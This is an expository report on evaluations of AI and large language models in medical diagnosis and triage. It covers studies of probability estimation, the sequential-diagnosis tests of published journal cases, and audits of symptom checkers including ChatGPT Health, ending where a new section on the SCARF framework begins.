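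Most of the error came from overestimating the chance of disease before the test. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, the median estimate of breast cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The correct ranges were 0.2–0.3% and 3–9%. Morgan and colleagues worked out the likelihood ratio implied by each person's two answers, and the median was 44, compared with 13 to 33 in the research. Even with a ratio of 44, someone who started at 0.25% would have ended at about 10%. For the exercise stress test for heart disease, though, practitioners also treated a positive result as about ten times stronger evidence than it is.

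Such estimates can affect treatment. One scenario described a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty passing it. Bacteria in his urine would not mean he needed treatment, yet 71% of practitioners would have given him antibiotics after a positive urine culture. For a woman with suspected pneumonia, 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics even after a clear chest X-ray. Practitioners may treat patients differently from how they answer a paper survey, and this survey didn't ask about lists of diagnoses from software. Still, practitioners who overestimate the probability of disease in familiar cases are unlikely to account correctly for the rarity of a disease on a list.

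### How LLMs estimate probabilities

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues asked GPT-4 each of Morgan's questions 100 times in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did the same with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The table gives the median estimates for the four patients.

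| Probability of disease | Correct range (%) | Practitioners (%) | GPT-4 (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| Pneumonia, after positive test | 46–65 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Breast cancer, after positive test | 3–9 | 50 | 8 | 3 |
| Heart disease, before test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Heart disease, after positive test | 2–11 | 70 | 69 | 11 |
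| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1 | 20 | 26 | 15 |
| Urinary infection, after positive test | 0–8.3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

GPT-4 also gave the right answer, 2%, to the question about the 1-in-1,000 disease, which is consistent with its resistance to base-rate neglect in the experiments with paired vignettes. It did less well when it had to supply the numbers itself. The question about the man's urine called his condition a urinary tract infection. Both models seem to have accepted this, but some practitioners noticed that he had no infection. For pneumonia, the practitioners and both models gave estimates far above the panel's range. They may all have made the same mistake, or the range may be too low for a smoker with fever, worsening breathlessness and reduced breath sounds.

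Rodman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the practitioners before testing and after negative results in all the cases. Part of this advantage comes from consistency. Before the urine test, GPT-4's typical estimate was further from the truth than the practitioners', but its average error was smaller because few of its answers were far off. This consistency is unsurprising, since all its answers came from one model and the practitioners' came from 553 people. Morgan and colleagues published the correct answers in 2021, so the models may also have learned from them.

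Later studies have used real patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. The models estimated each patient's probability of sepsis, an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. On average, their estimates separated patients with and without these conditions no better than chance. A conventional statistical model trained on the hospital's own data did better. The LLMs' estimates were also unstable. For heart failure, Llama's probabilities were wrong by an average of 77 percentage points, but by only 1 point when the prompt included the patient's sex. A small average gap doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model that gave every patient the base rate would be well calibrated but couldn't tell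 patients apart.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models revise their estimates properly as a patient's condition changes. Zeng and Zhang used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator, and asked for the risk of ventilation within 24 hours at several points in each stay. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It adjusted its estimates in the right direction when given new evidence. When it saw the same evidence again, it left its estimate unchanged 97% of the time, which is correct because repeated information shouldn't count twice. However, it reacted more strongly to clear signs of deterioration than to matching signs of improvement.

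Qwen3-8B also relied too much on its earlier estimates. When the researchers kept the patient's current data the same and changed the supplied earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by an average of 26 points. Under Bayes' rule, an earlier probability should influence a later one only if it contains information that the current data lack, and the researchers had made this one up. In ordinary care, seeing its own previous estimate made the model less accurate in 46% of later assessments and more accurate in 30%. Average error also rose in all eight open models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Qwen3-8B was hardly better than chance at this task, so the result doesn't show how a leading model would behave. It does suggest that a program should calculate each new estimate from the evidence rather than from its last answer.

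Current models can be much better at judging when they are right. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with several models designed to attach a probability to each answer. GPT-6 Sol gave a diagnosis a probability of at least 90% in about 23 of 52 written cases (44%), and was right every time. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12% for these diagnoses. Jev, one of the other models, was well calibrated on rheumatology examination questions but overconfident on the written rheumatology cases.

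The researchers also removed the correct diagnosis from the options in some cases. At a cut-off of 90%, six of the nine set-ups tested would still have let through a wrong answer. A program faces much the same situation when a patient has a rare disease that the program has no information about.

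## Tests on published difficult cases

The calculations in the previous section require a tool's sensitivity and specificity in an ordinary clinic, but most published scores for AI diagnosis come from hard cases that medical journals print to teach doctors. The best known are the Massachusetts General Hospital case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes. In each one, a specialist reasons through a patient's puzzling findings, and a colleague then reveals the diagnosis, often supported by a biopsy or another definitive test.

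### From case report to score

*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (2024) describes a typical procedure. The researchers took 75 of these conferences, cut each text off just before the expert discussed the possible diagnoses, and removed references to figures and tables. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a differential diagnosis four times per case, because a model's answers vary. In tests like this, a grader looks for the published diagnosis on each list and notes its position to calculate top-k accuracy. A later section describes Google's test of its AMIE system on 302 such cases.

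A model's score depends heavily on how much of the published case it is given. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* used only the first speaker's account of the patient, because a correct diagnosis is most valuable when it can still guide the choice of tests. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025) measured the effect on 104 difficult cases. With only the patient's history and physical examination, the best model put the right diagnosis first in 42.2% of cases. With basic laboratory and imaging results added, the best score was 55.9%. A third stage added advanced tests such as biopsies, which can come close to naming the disease.

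Hospital records raise a similar problem. For *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, researchers deleted every stated diagnosis from patients' admission records but left in the descriptions from pathology reports. For some blood diseases, a pathologist's description of the cells largely determines the diagnosis.

The team that used the 75 conferences tried three prompts on ten of the cases and kept the one that most often led the model to put the right diagnosis first. In that prompt, the team asked the model to include rare diseases if they were the best explanation. That is a fair hint for a journal case, but such hints can change which diseases a model names, as they did in the quiz prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

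### Tests in which the model must ask

A case report presents all at once the findings that a doctor had to think to look for. Researchers can release them in stages instead, as in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026), where each model named three candidate diseases from the history, then received test reports and gave a final diagnosis. But the researchers still chose which test results the models received.

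In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft left that decision to the model. They turned 304 *New England Journal* cases into a kind of game in which a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The player can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, but can commit only once.

A second LLM, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. It would refuse a request for "blood work", for example, but answer a request for a named blood test. If the original article doesn't mention the test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. The researchers had first tried "not available", but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Doctors who checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems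 and decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

A third LLM, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be much the same. The researchers also added up the cost of each investigation, counting a round of questions as a $300 visit and pricing tests from a large US health system's 2023 list.

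Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

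The table shows the average results. The three MAI-DxO versions all use o3.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3. The panel without a budget cost 40% less than o3 alone and was 3.3 percentage points more accurate, though the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average improvement across models was 11 percentage points. Spending more on tests brought diminishing returns. Removing the budget added two correct diagnoses per hundred cases for about $2,340 more per case, or roughly $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

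The Judge was also o3, and LLM graders can favour answers from their own model family. Microsoft's doctors checked for this by grading 112 of the diagnoses themselves, half from MAI-DxO and half from the human participants. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought its grade was too strict.

### The comparison doctors

Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They had no limit on time or tests, but the researchers told them not to use search engines, LLMs or other online medical information, partly because a search could have found the published case. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best doctor got 41% right.

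The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table's figures for the AI systems cover all 304. This doesn't seem to have favoured the AI systems, which tended to do slightly better on those 56. The bigger problem is that a generalist with such a patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient, and the game allowed none of these. The 19.9% is therefore a measure of how much rare and specialised medicine a generalist can recall unaided, not of how often patients like these go undiagnosed.

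*Science* published a later version of the work in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the difficult cases. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) puts accuracy at 83.2% for the system and 36.1% for doctors who could consult reference materials. A Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), gives 22% for doctors without references, close to the 2025 result. Textbooks and internet searches therefore seem to have closed less than a quarter of the gap between doctors and the system. The same report cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in real hospitals.

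The new version added 325 records of emergency department admissions, which are closer to everyday medicine than journal cases. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80.3% of them, and the doctors 46.8%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the system's results depend strongly on the underlying model and that its gains in emergency cases were limited. The simulated panel may therefore have contributed little to MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors in these cases.

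Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study of real emergency patients in Boston, in which the lead was smaller again. Researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. At triage, the first point, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for a doctor. These tests differ in their models, doctors and grading, so they can't establish a trend. But AI's lead over generalists on journal cases will probably be smaller on a hospital's own patients.

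### Naming the disease and weighing the alternatives

In an April 2026 study, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, the same 29 standard teaching cases in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

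This doesn't contradict the high scores on journal cases, where a list passes if it includes the disease the patient had. The Mass General Brigham lists had to include what a careful doctor should consider at that stage, whatever the patient turned out to have. If a man with chest pain is having a heart attack, a list naming only a heart attack would get full marks on a journal case but could fail the Mass General Brigham evaluation, because a clot in the lung or a torn aorta was still possible when the doctor had to choose which tests to order.

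In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, one of the researchers, says the early list matters because it determines which tests a patient has, and time spent on diseases that shouldn't be on it could delay care for a stroke. He also says that models can't reason from limited information as a doctor can. The study only weakly supports this claim, because it measured the models against a manual and not against doctors answering the same questions. The 80% failure rate also doesn't distinguish lists that left out a dangerous disease from lists that left out a minor one.

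The researchers combined results from five areas, including differential diagnosis, testing and final diagnosis, into one score called PrIME-LLM. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes the score as the area of a polygon whose corners are a model's five results, each plotted on its own axis. Succi says this penalises uneven performance, which an average would hide. But the penalty can be small. If the axes are evenly spaced, a model with 90% in four areas and 20% in the fifth scores 56%, while a model with 76% in every area, the same average, scores 58%. The order of the axes can matter more. A model with two results of 20% and three of 90% scores 40% if the weak areas are next to each other on the chart and 31% if they are not.

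A test on blood cancer cases found the same weakness in newer models. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 complex cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to planning long-term treatment, and the models had to request information one item at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis, 58.8% for treatment recommendations and 43.6% for reasoning about the differential, which was the weakest skill in all 32 models.

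The models also stopped asking too soon. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where several asked for just one or two items and did not get the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that gathered more information tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.69). But asking for more might not have raised their scores, since a stronger model may both ask better questions and reason better about the answers.

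Braitsch and colleagues attribute much of the failure to anchoring and premature closure, biases that psychologists also describe in inexperienced doctors. Their data only partly support this. Two-thirds of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right were still not fully right in the third round, which fits anchoring. But about half of the correct first-round diagnoses lost marks later, mainly because the third round required a more precise answer.

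In one case, models correctly diagnosed a precursor of leukaemia and later recognised that it had become acute myeloid leukaemia, but got only partial credit because they didn't give its full subtype and risk group. Doctors need those details to choose a treatment, but omitting them is a different mistake from sticking with a wrong diagnosis. When the researchers examined the models' written reasoning directly, they found a bias or another reasoning error in only 8.8% of assessments.

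### Patients whom specialists could not diagnose

Journal cases are hard, but doctors had solved them well enough to publish them. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme, takes patients whose own doctors have found no explanation for their illness. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* tested two LLMs on 90 of its cases. Half the patients had fallen ill before they were eight months old, and the median time from first symptoms to the end of the network's evaluation was 7.6 years.

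The better model's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 12 of 90 patients (13.3%), compared with nine (10.0%) for the other model and five (5.6%) for clinical review. Only the better model's lead over clinical review was statistically significant. The better model's list might have helped the doctors in 23.3% of cases, and the other model's in 16.7%.

These results are far below the roughly 80% on journal cases. The tests used different models and methods, but much of the gap probably arises because several doctors had already failed to diagnose these patients. Still, a correct diagnosis for one patient in eight could be very valuable after years of searching, and the better model took five seconds and cost three cents per case. Following up the lists would cost more, because the other seven patients also get one and their doctors can't tell in advance which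 list is useful.

### What the case writer has already done

Nori and colleagues print one of their opening summaries, which describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on a lung scan. His haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, was 56.9%, when in men it is usually below about 50%. In a man with fever and failing lungs in Argentina, the high figure points towards hantavirus, which rodents carry. A doctor in a busy emergency department would have seen that figure among dozens of other results, most of them irrelevant, but whoever wrote the summary put it in the second sentence.

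Sequential tests reduce this help but don't remove it. The Gatekeeper's file comes from an article a specialist wrote after learning the diagnosis, so the history is coherent and the important findings are available to anyone who asks for them. Real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and a doctor may not know which of their complaints belong together. The emergency records avoid some of this because nobody wrote them to teach, but their reference standard is the recorded outcome, which may be wrong.

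The cases are also unusual because editors choose them for difficulty and teaching value. As with the radiology quiz cases, a high score may partly reflect a readiness to name rare diseases. Nori and colleagues say they don't know whether their gains would carry over to common conditions.

### Cases the model may have seen before

If a case was in an LLM's training data, the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working out the diagnosis. The *New England Journal* cases are behind a paywall, but training data may still include them or other publications that discuss them. Researchers usually guard against this by testing a model on cases published after its training data end. Nori and colleagues therefore kept the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 away from their developers until the system was finished. Most had appeared after the models' training data ended, and scores on them were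 no lower than on older cases.

This is good evidence against large-scale memorisation, but it can't exclude a smaller effect. With 56 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points, so a modest advantage on remembered cases would be too small to detect. The safeguard is also temporary. A case from 2025 was new to o3 but may not be new to a model trained in 2026, which makes the newest models' scores the hardest to interpret. Researchers can keep using the method only if they keep collecting new cases.

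The models are more likely to have been trained on the 29 Mass General Brigham cases. Succi says the group used the same questions in its first study in February 2023, and the researchers couldn't rule out prior exposure. Memorisation might explain some of the 90% success on final diagnoses, but it can't explain all the results, because a model that had memorised the manual's answers should also have done well on the differentials.

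Newer models generally do better. In the blood cancer test, scores rose with the model's release date (a correlation of 0.51), and Claude Opus 4.6 fully corrected seven of its eight faulty first-round diagnoses. But Succi saw little improvement in differential diagnosis between 2023 and 2025. Companies have released stronger models since both studies, including GPT-6 Sol, which made no mistakes in its most confident answers on the rheumatology cases described earlier.

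### No patient with nothing wrong

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft's 304 journal cases include no healthy people and nobody with a minor complaint, so the test can't measure false positives. The 325 emergency records can't either, because those patients were all ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Neither set can show how often the system would suggest lymphoma to someone with a viral infection.

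Unlike top-k scoring, Microsoft's test penalises incorrect extra diagnoses in the final answer. A correct diagnosis with an unrelated one attached scores three out of five, which counts as wrong.

The game is more lenient about the tests along the way. Each test costs the player money, but a biopsy can't cause bleeding and a scan involves no wait. Needless tests are also less likely to mislead, because the Gatekeeper's invented results have to be consistent with the rest of the case. In real life, scans often show harmless lumps that lead to further scans. A system that orders tests freely could therefore look better in the game than it would in a hospital.

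Researchers could add records of people who recovered without treatment to the game's journal cases, have the Gatekeeper return some misleading results, and let the player end a case by asking the patient to come back in two weeks. They could then report how many healthy people the system sent for a scan or a biopsy, as well as how many rare diseases it found.

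## Audits with written test patients

Unlike the journal cases in the previous section, audits of public tools usually include patients with minor complaints, because "stay at home" is one of the answers a symptom checker can give. Researchers take a fixed set of vignettes and decide the right diagnosis and level of urgency for each. They then type the vignettes into an app or chatbot and score its replies. They don't need the maker's cooperation, and they can give every tool the same patients.

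### The 2015 audit and later reviews

Later audits followed the method that Semigran and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2015. They took 45 vignettes from medical textbooks and similar sources. Fifteen patients needed emergency care, 15 needed to see a doctor less urgently, and 15 could look after themselves. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) describes how two doctors rated each case separately and discussed their disagreements before a single researcher entered every case into every tool.

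*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 23 symptom checkers put the right diagnosis first in 34% of cases and gave the right triage advice in 57%. The best tool put the right diagnosis first in 50% of cases and the worst in 5%. Triage advice was correct for 80% of emergencies and 55% of non-urgent cases. These two groups and the self-care cases were equal in size, so the overall 57% implies that the tools were right on a little over a third of the self-care cases. Any mistake on a self-care case advises more care than the patient needs, so errors of this kind made up about half of all triage errors, if not more.

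Wallace and colleagues reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. The right diagnosis came first in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the study, and triage advice was correct in 49% to 90%. The choice of cases explains some of this spread. WebMD, which eight of the studies tested, put the right diagnosis first for 53% of a set of Australian vignettes but for only 3% of hepatitis C patients in an emergency department. Symptom checkers usually give more accurate triage advice for emergencies than for non-urgent cases, but on eye problems WebMD's advice was correct for 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-urgent cases.

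*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, compared the triage accuracy of these tools with that of laypeople. Symptom checkers were correct in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, LLMs in 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople with no tool in 47.3% to 62.4%. A tool that is right 60% of the time may therefore not help someone who would have done as well alone. The three ranges come from different studies with different cases, so they don't prove that LLMs are more accurate than laypeople. The reviewers advised neither for nor against these tools in general.

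### The ChatGPT Health audit

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added examination findings and laboratory results.

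Three doctors on the team gave each of the 60 vignettes one of four urgency levels. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The doctors agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90), but they worked from guidelines that one of them had collected for each case, so independent doctors might agree less.

The researchers then ran each vignette under 16 conditions. They varied the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether the message included a remark from a friend or relative, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. This produced 960 answers. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

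| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Among patients without an emergency, ChatGPT Health sent to the emergency room about a fifth of those who needed a doctor within a day or two and none of those who could stay at home. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrongly reported that it sent no patient without an emergency there.

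ChatGPT Health raised far fewer false alarms when it had test results, overstating the urgency of the home-care cases in 34% of answers, compared with 95% when it had only symptoms. In one scenario, it always told a young man with a sore throat and a slight fever to stay at home when he had a negative strep test, but advised him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when he didn't. A cautious doctor might also want to test him for strep. Few people at home have laboratory results, so the 95% is closer to what they would experience.

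The finding that 52% of emergencies received too little urgency made the headlines. That figure is 33 of 64 answers, and the 64 answers covered only two scenarios. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The other scenario was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The audit's supplementary tables show that ChatGPT Health sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department in all 16 answers based on symptoms alone, and in 11 of 16 when it also had his laboratory results.

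The man with asthma had used his inhaler four times without full relief. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in his blood was slightly high. People breathing hard usually have a low level, so this suggests that he was tiring. ChatGPT Health noted the warning sign in some of its explanations but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

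After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for these patients in all 128 answers. Combining these four with the original two emergencies lowers the failure rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the tool would fail someone with an emergency, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

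### Friends' remarks, stated confidence and crisis banners

Some vignettes included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable, the tool's answer differed from its answer to the plain vignette 13.3% of the time with such a remark and 3.3% of the time without one. Of the 32 answers that changed after a remark, 30 were still acceptable. In clear-cut cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

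This is weaker than the claim in DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) that friends and family easily persuaded the tool. Some of the remarks were falsely reassuring and others falsely alarming. Of the 40 changed answers, including eight without a remark, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. The published figures therefore don't isolate the effect of relatives playing symptoms down.

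The patient's race and sex had no significant effect either, but the study was too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter. The data are consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage of Black patients to 14 points more.

The researchers also asked the tool how confident it was. According to the journal's published *Peer Review File*, its average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, so its confidence would have given a user almost no warning of a mistake.

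A separate test checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner when a patient described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The dispute over the triage figures hardly affects this finding, because the banner is separate from the triage advice.

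### The dispute over forced answers

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. One peer reviewer doubted that patients write this way and suggested letting the tool answer freely. Another objected that nobody had checked the vignettes against real users' messages, and that people with true emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance. The researchers replied that the fixed format made answers comparable. They confirmed that they had tried no other wording and listed the forced choice among the study's limitations.

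OpenAI made a similar objection. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told DHInsights that it designed the tool for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions with more details. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI had opened the tool to only a limited number of users and was still improving its safety.

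Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that if the tool under-triages emergencies when the information is clear and complete, it is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts patients give. This is plausible but doesn't follow from their data, because a follow-up question might bring out the fact that makes a case urgent. In their results, more complete information didn't help with emergencies. The tool under-triaged 56% of them with test results and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

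David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, who work on health informatics in Australia, tested the objection in an experiment. The first version of their paper attributed the measured triage failures to the test format rather than the models' abilities. The revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a second study and partly withdraws that claim.

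In the first study, the researchers wrote their own version of the asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they answered in their own words, so their failures on this case came entirely from the multiple-choice format. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

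The second study tested six models on the audit's 60 vignettes in four formats. A doctor checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the facts and urgency of the originals. Two LLMs converted free-text answers into letters.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit's exact prompt, forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Audit's wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
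| Patient-style rewrite, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style rewrite, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here free text made the results worse. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies was placed in the 24-to-48-hour category, but the advice was often more urgent than that. The typical advice to the diabetic patient without laboratory results was to check his blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale had no option for same-day care. Across all the free-text answers, 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

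Auditors have treated such conditional advice in different ways. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* tested an early ChatGPT on the 2015 vignettes, one of which describes a woman with worsening asthma. ChatGPT told her to seek emergency care if she had difficulty breathing, and otherwise to see her doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers marked this correct because the woman in the vignette was short of breath. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told their LLM judges to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. Under that rule, the same answer could have been marked wrong. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British audit, the health service's online checker told a patient with a dangerous rise in eye pressure to speak to a nurse by phone. The researchers scored this as under-triage, though a nurse might have sent the patient to hospital minutes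 later.

### What each side has shown

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave the same asthma patient less urgent advice than the study's doctors wanted. The forced-choice format can't be the whole explanation. The six models in the reply sent him to the emergency department in all 12 runs that used the same forced-choice prompt and the version of the case with test results. ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 runs under the same conditions. It ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini, which may explain the difference.

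The audit doesn't show that the tool misses half of all emergencies. One reviewer remarked that the 16 conditions made the test look larger than it was, since most of them hardly changed the answers. Using them was much like asking about the same two patients many times.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the format can change a measured failure rate from 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health in Australia, so their results don't show that it is safe. They also ran only the plain version of each vignette, without remarks from friends, which may matter. In a smaller check with the audit's exact prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the diabetic patient without laboratory results to the emergency department in all eight versions without a friend's remark, but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there in all 16 versions.

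They also suggest that the fair comparison for ChatGPT Health uses its answers to the plain versions, where it under-triaged one of four emergencies. But four answers are too few to support a rate, and one of the three successes was the asthma patient without test results, whom it sent to the emergency department in the plain version but in none of his other 15.

A medical disagreement affects the 52% figure most. The doctor who checked the reply's data didn't accept that emergency care was the only defensible advice for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite asthma guidelines for their stricter view. If the doctor is right, 28 of the 33 failures disappear, leaving only the 5 of 32 answers in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged the diabetic patient. A panel of emergency and lung specialists from outside both teams could settle this more easily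 than another round of prompts.

Results for other models suggest that they also under-triage, but less often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on patients' questions about breathing and the lungs, in which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). OpenAI has also replaced or expanded its own service. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* describes a later launch, Health in ChatGPT, which the January audit did not cover.

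### Who types, and which patients

Kopka and Feufel describe weaknesses that affect all these audits, whatever the answer format. A short vignette doesn't contain the answer to every question a symptom checker asks, so the person entering it must fill the gaps. Clinicians use medical judgement, while laypeople guess or skip the question, so the same tool can give different advice about the same vignette. An LLM's advice can vary even when the text entered is identical.

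Like the journal cases, the vignettes are tidier than real life, and they include facts that a patient at home wouldn't know or wouldn't think to mention. Some describe problems that people rarely look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* used information from 37 real emergency patients instead of written cases. Ada gave unsafe advice to 14% of them, WebMD to 19%, GPT-4 to 22% and GPT-3.5 to 41%. But people who have gone to an emergency department are not typical app users either.

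The mix of cases distorts the overall scores most. A third of the 2015 vignettes were emergencies. If 5% of real users had an emergency, 35% needed a doctor less urgently and 60% could stay at home, the same tools' overall triage accuracy would fall from 57% to about 45%, because they did worst on patients who could stay at home.

The mix also affects the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms. In the audit, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and told 65% of patients who needed only to rest at home to see a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people use it, of whom 10 have an emergency and 500 need only to rest at home. Although the two error rates look similar, it would underestimate the urgency of about five emergencies and tell about 320 people to see a doctor unnecessarily.

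### The SCARF framework

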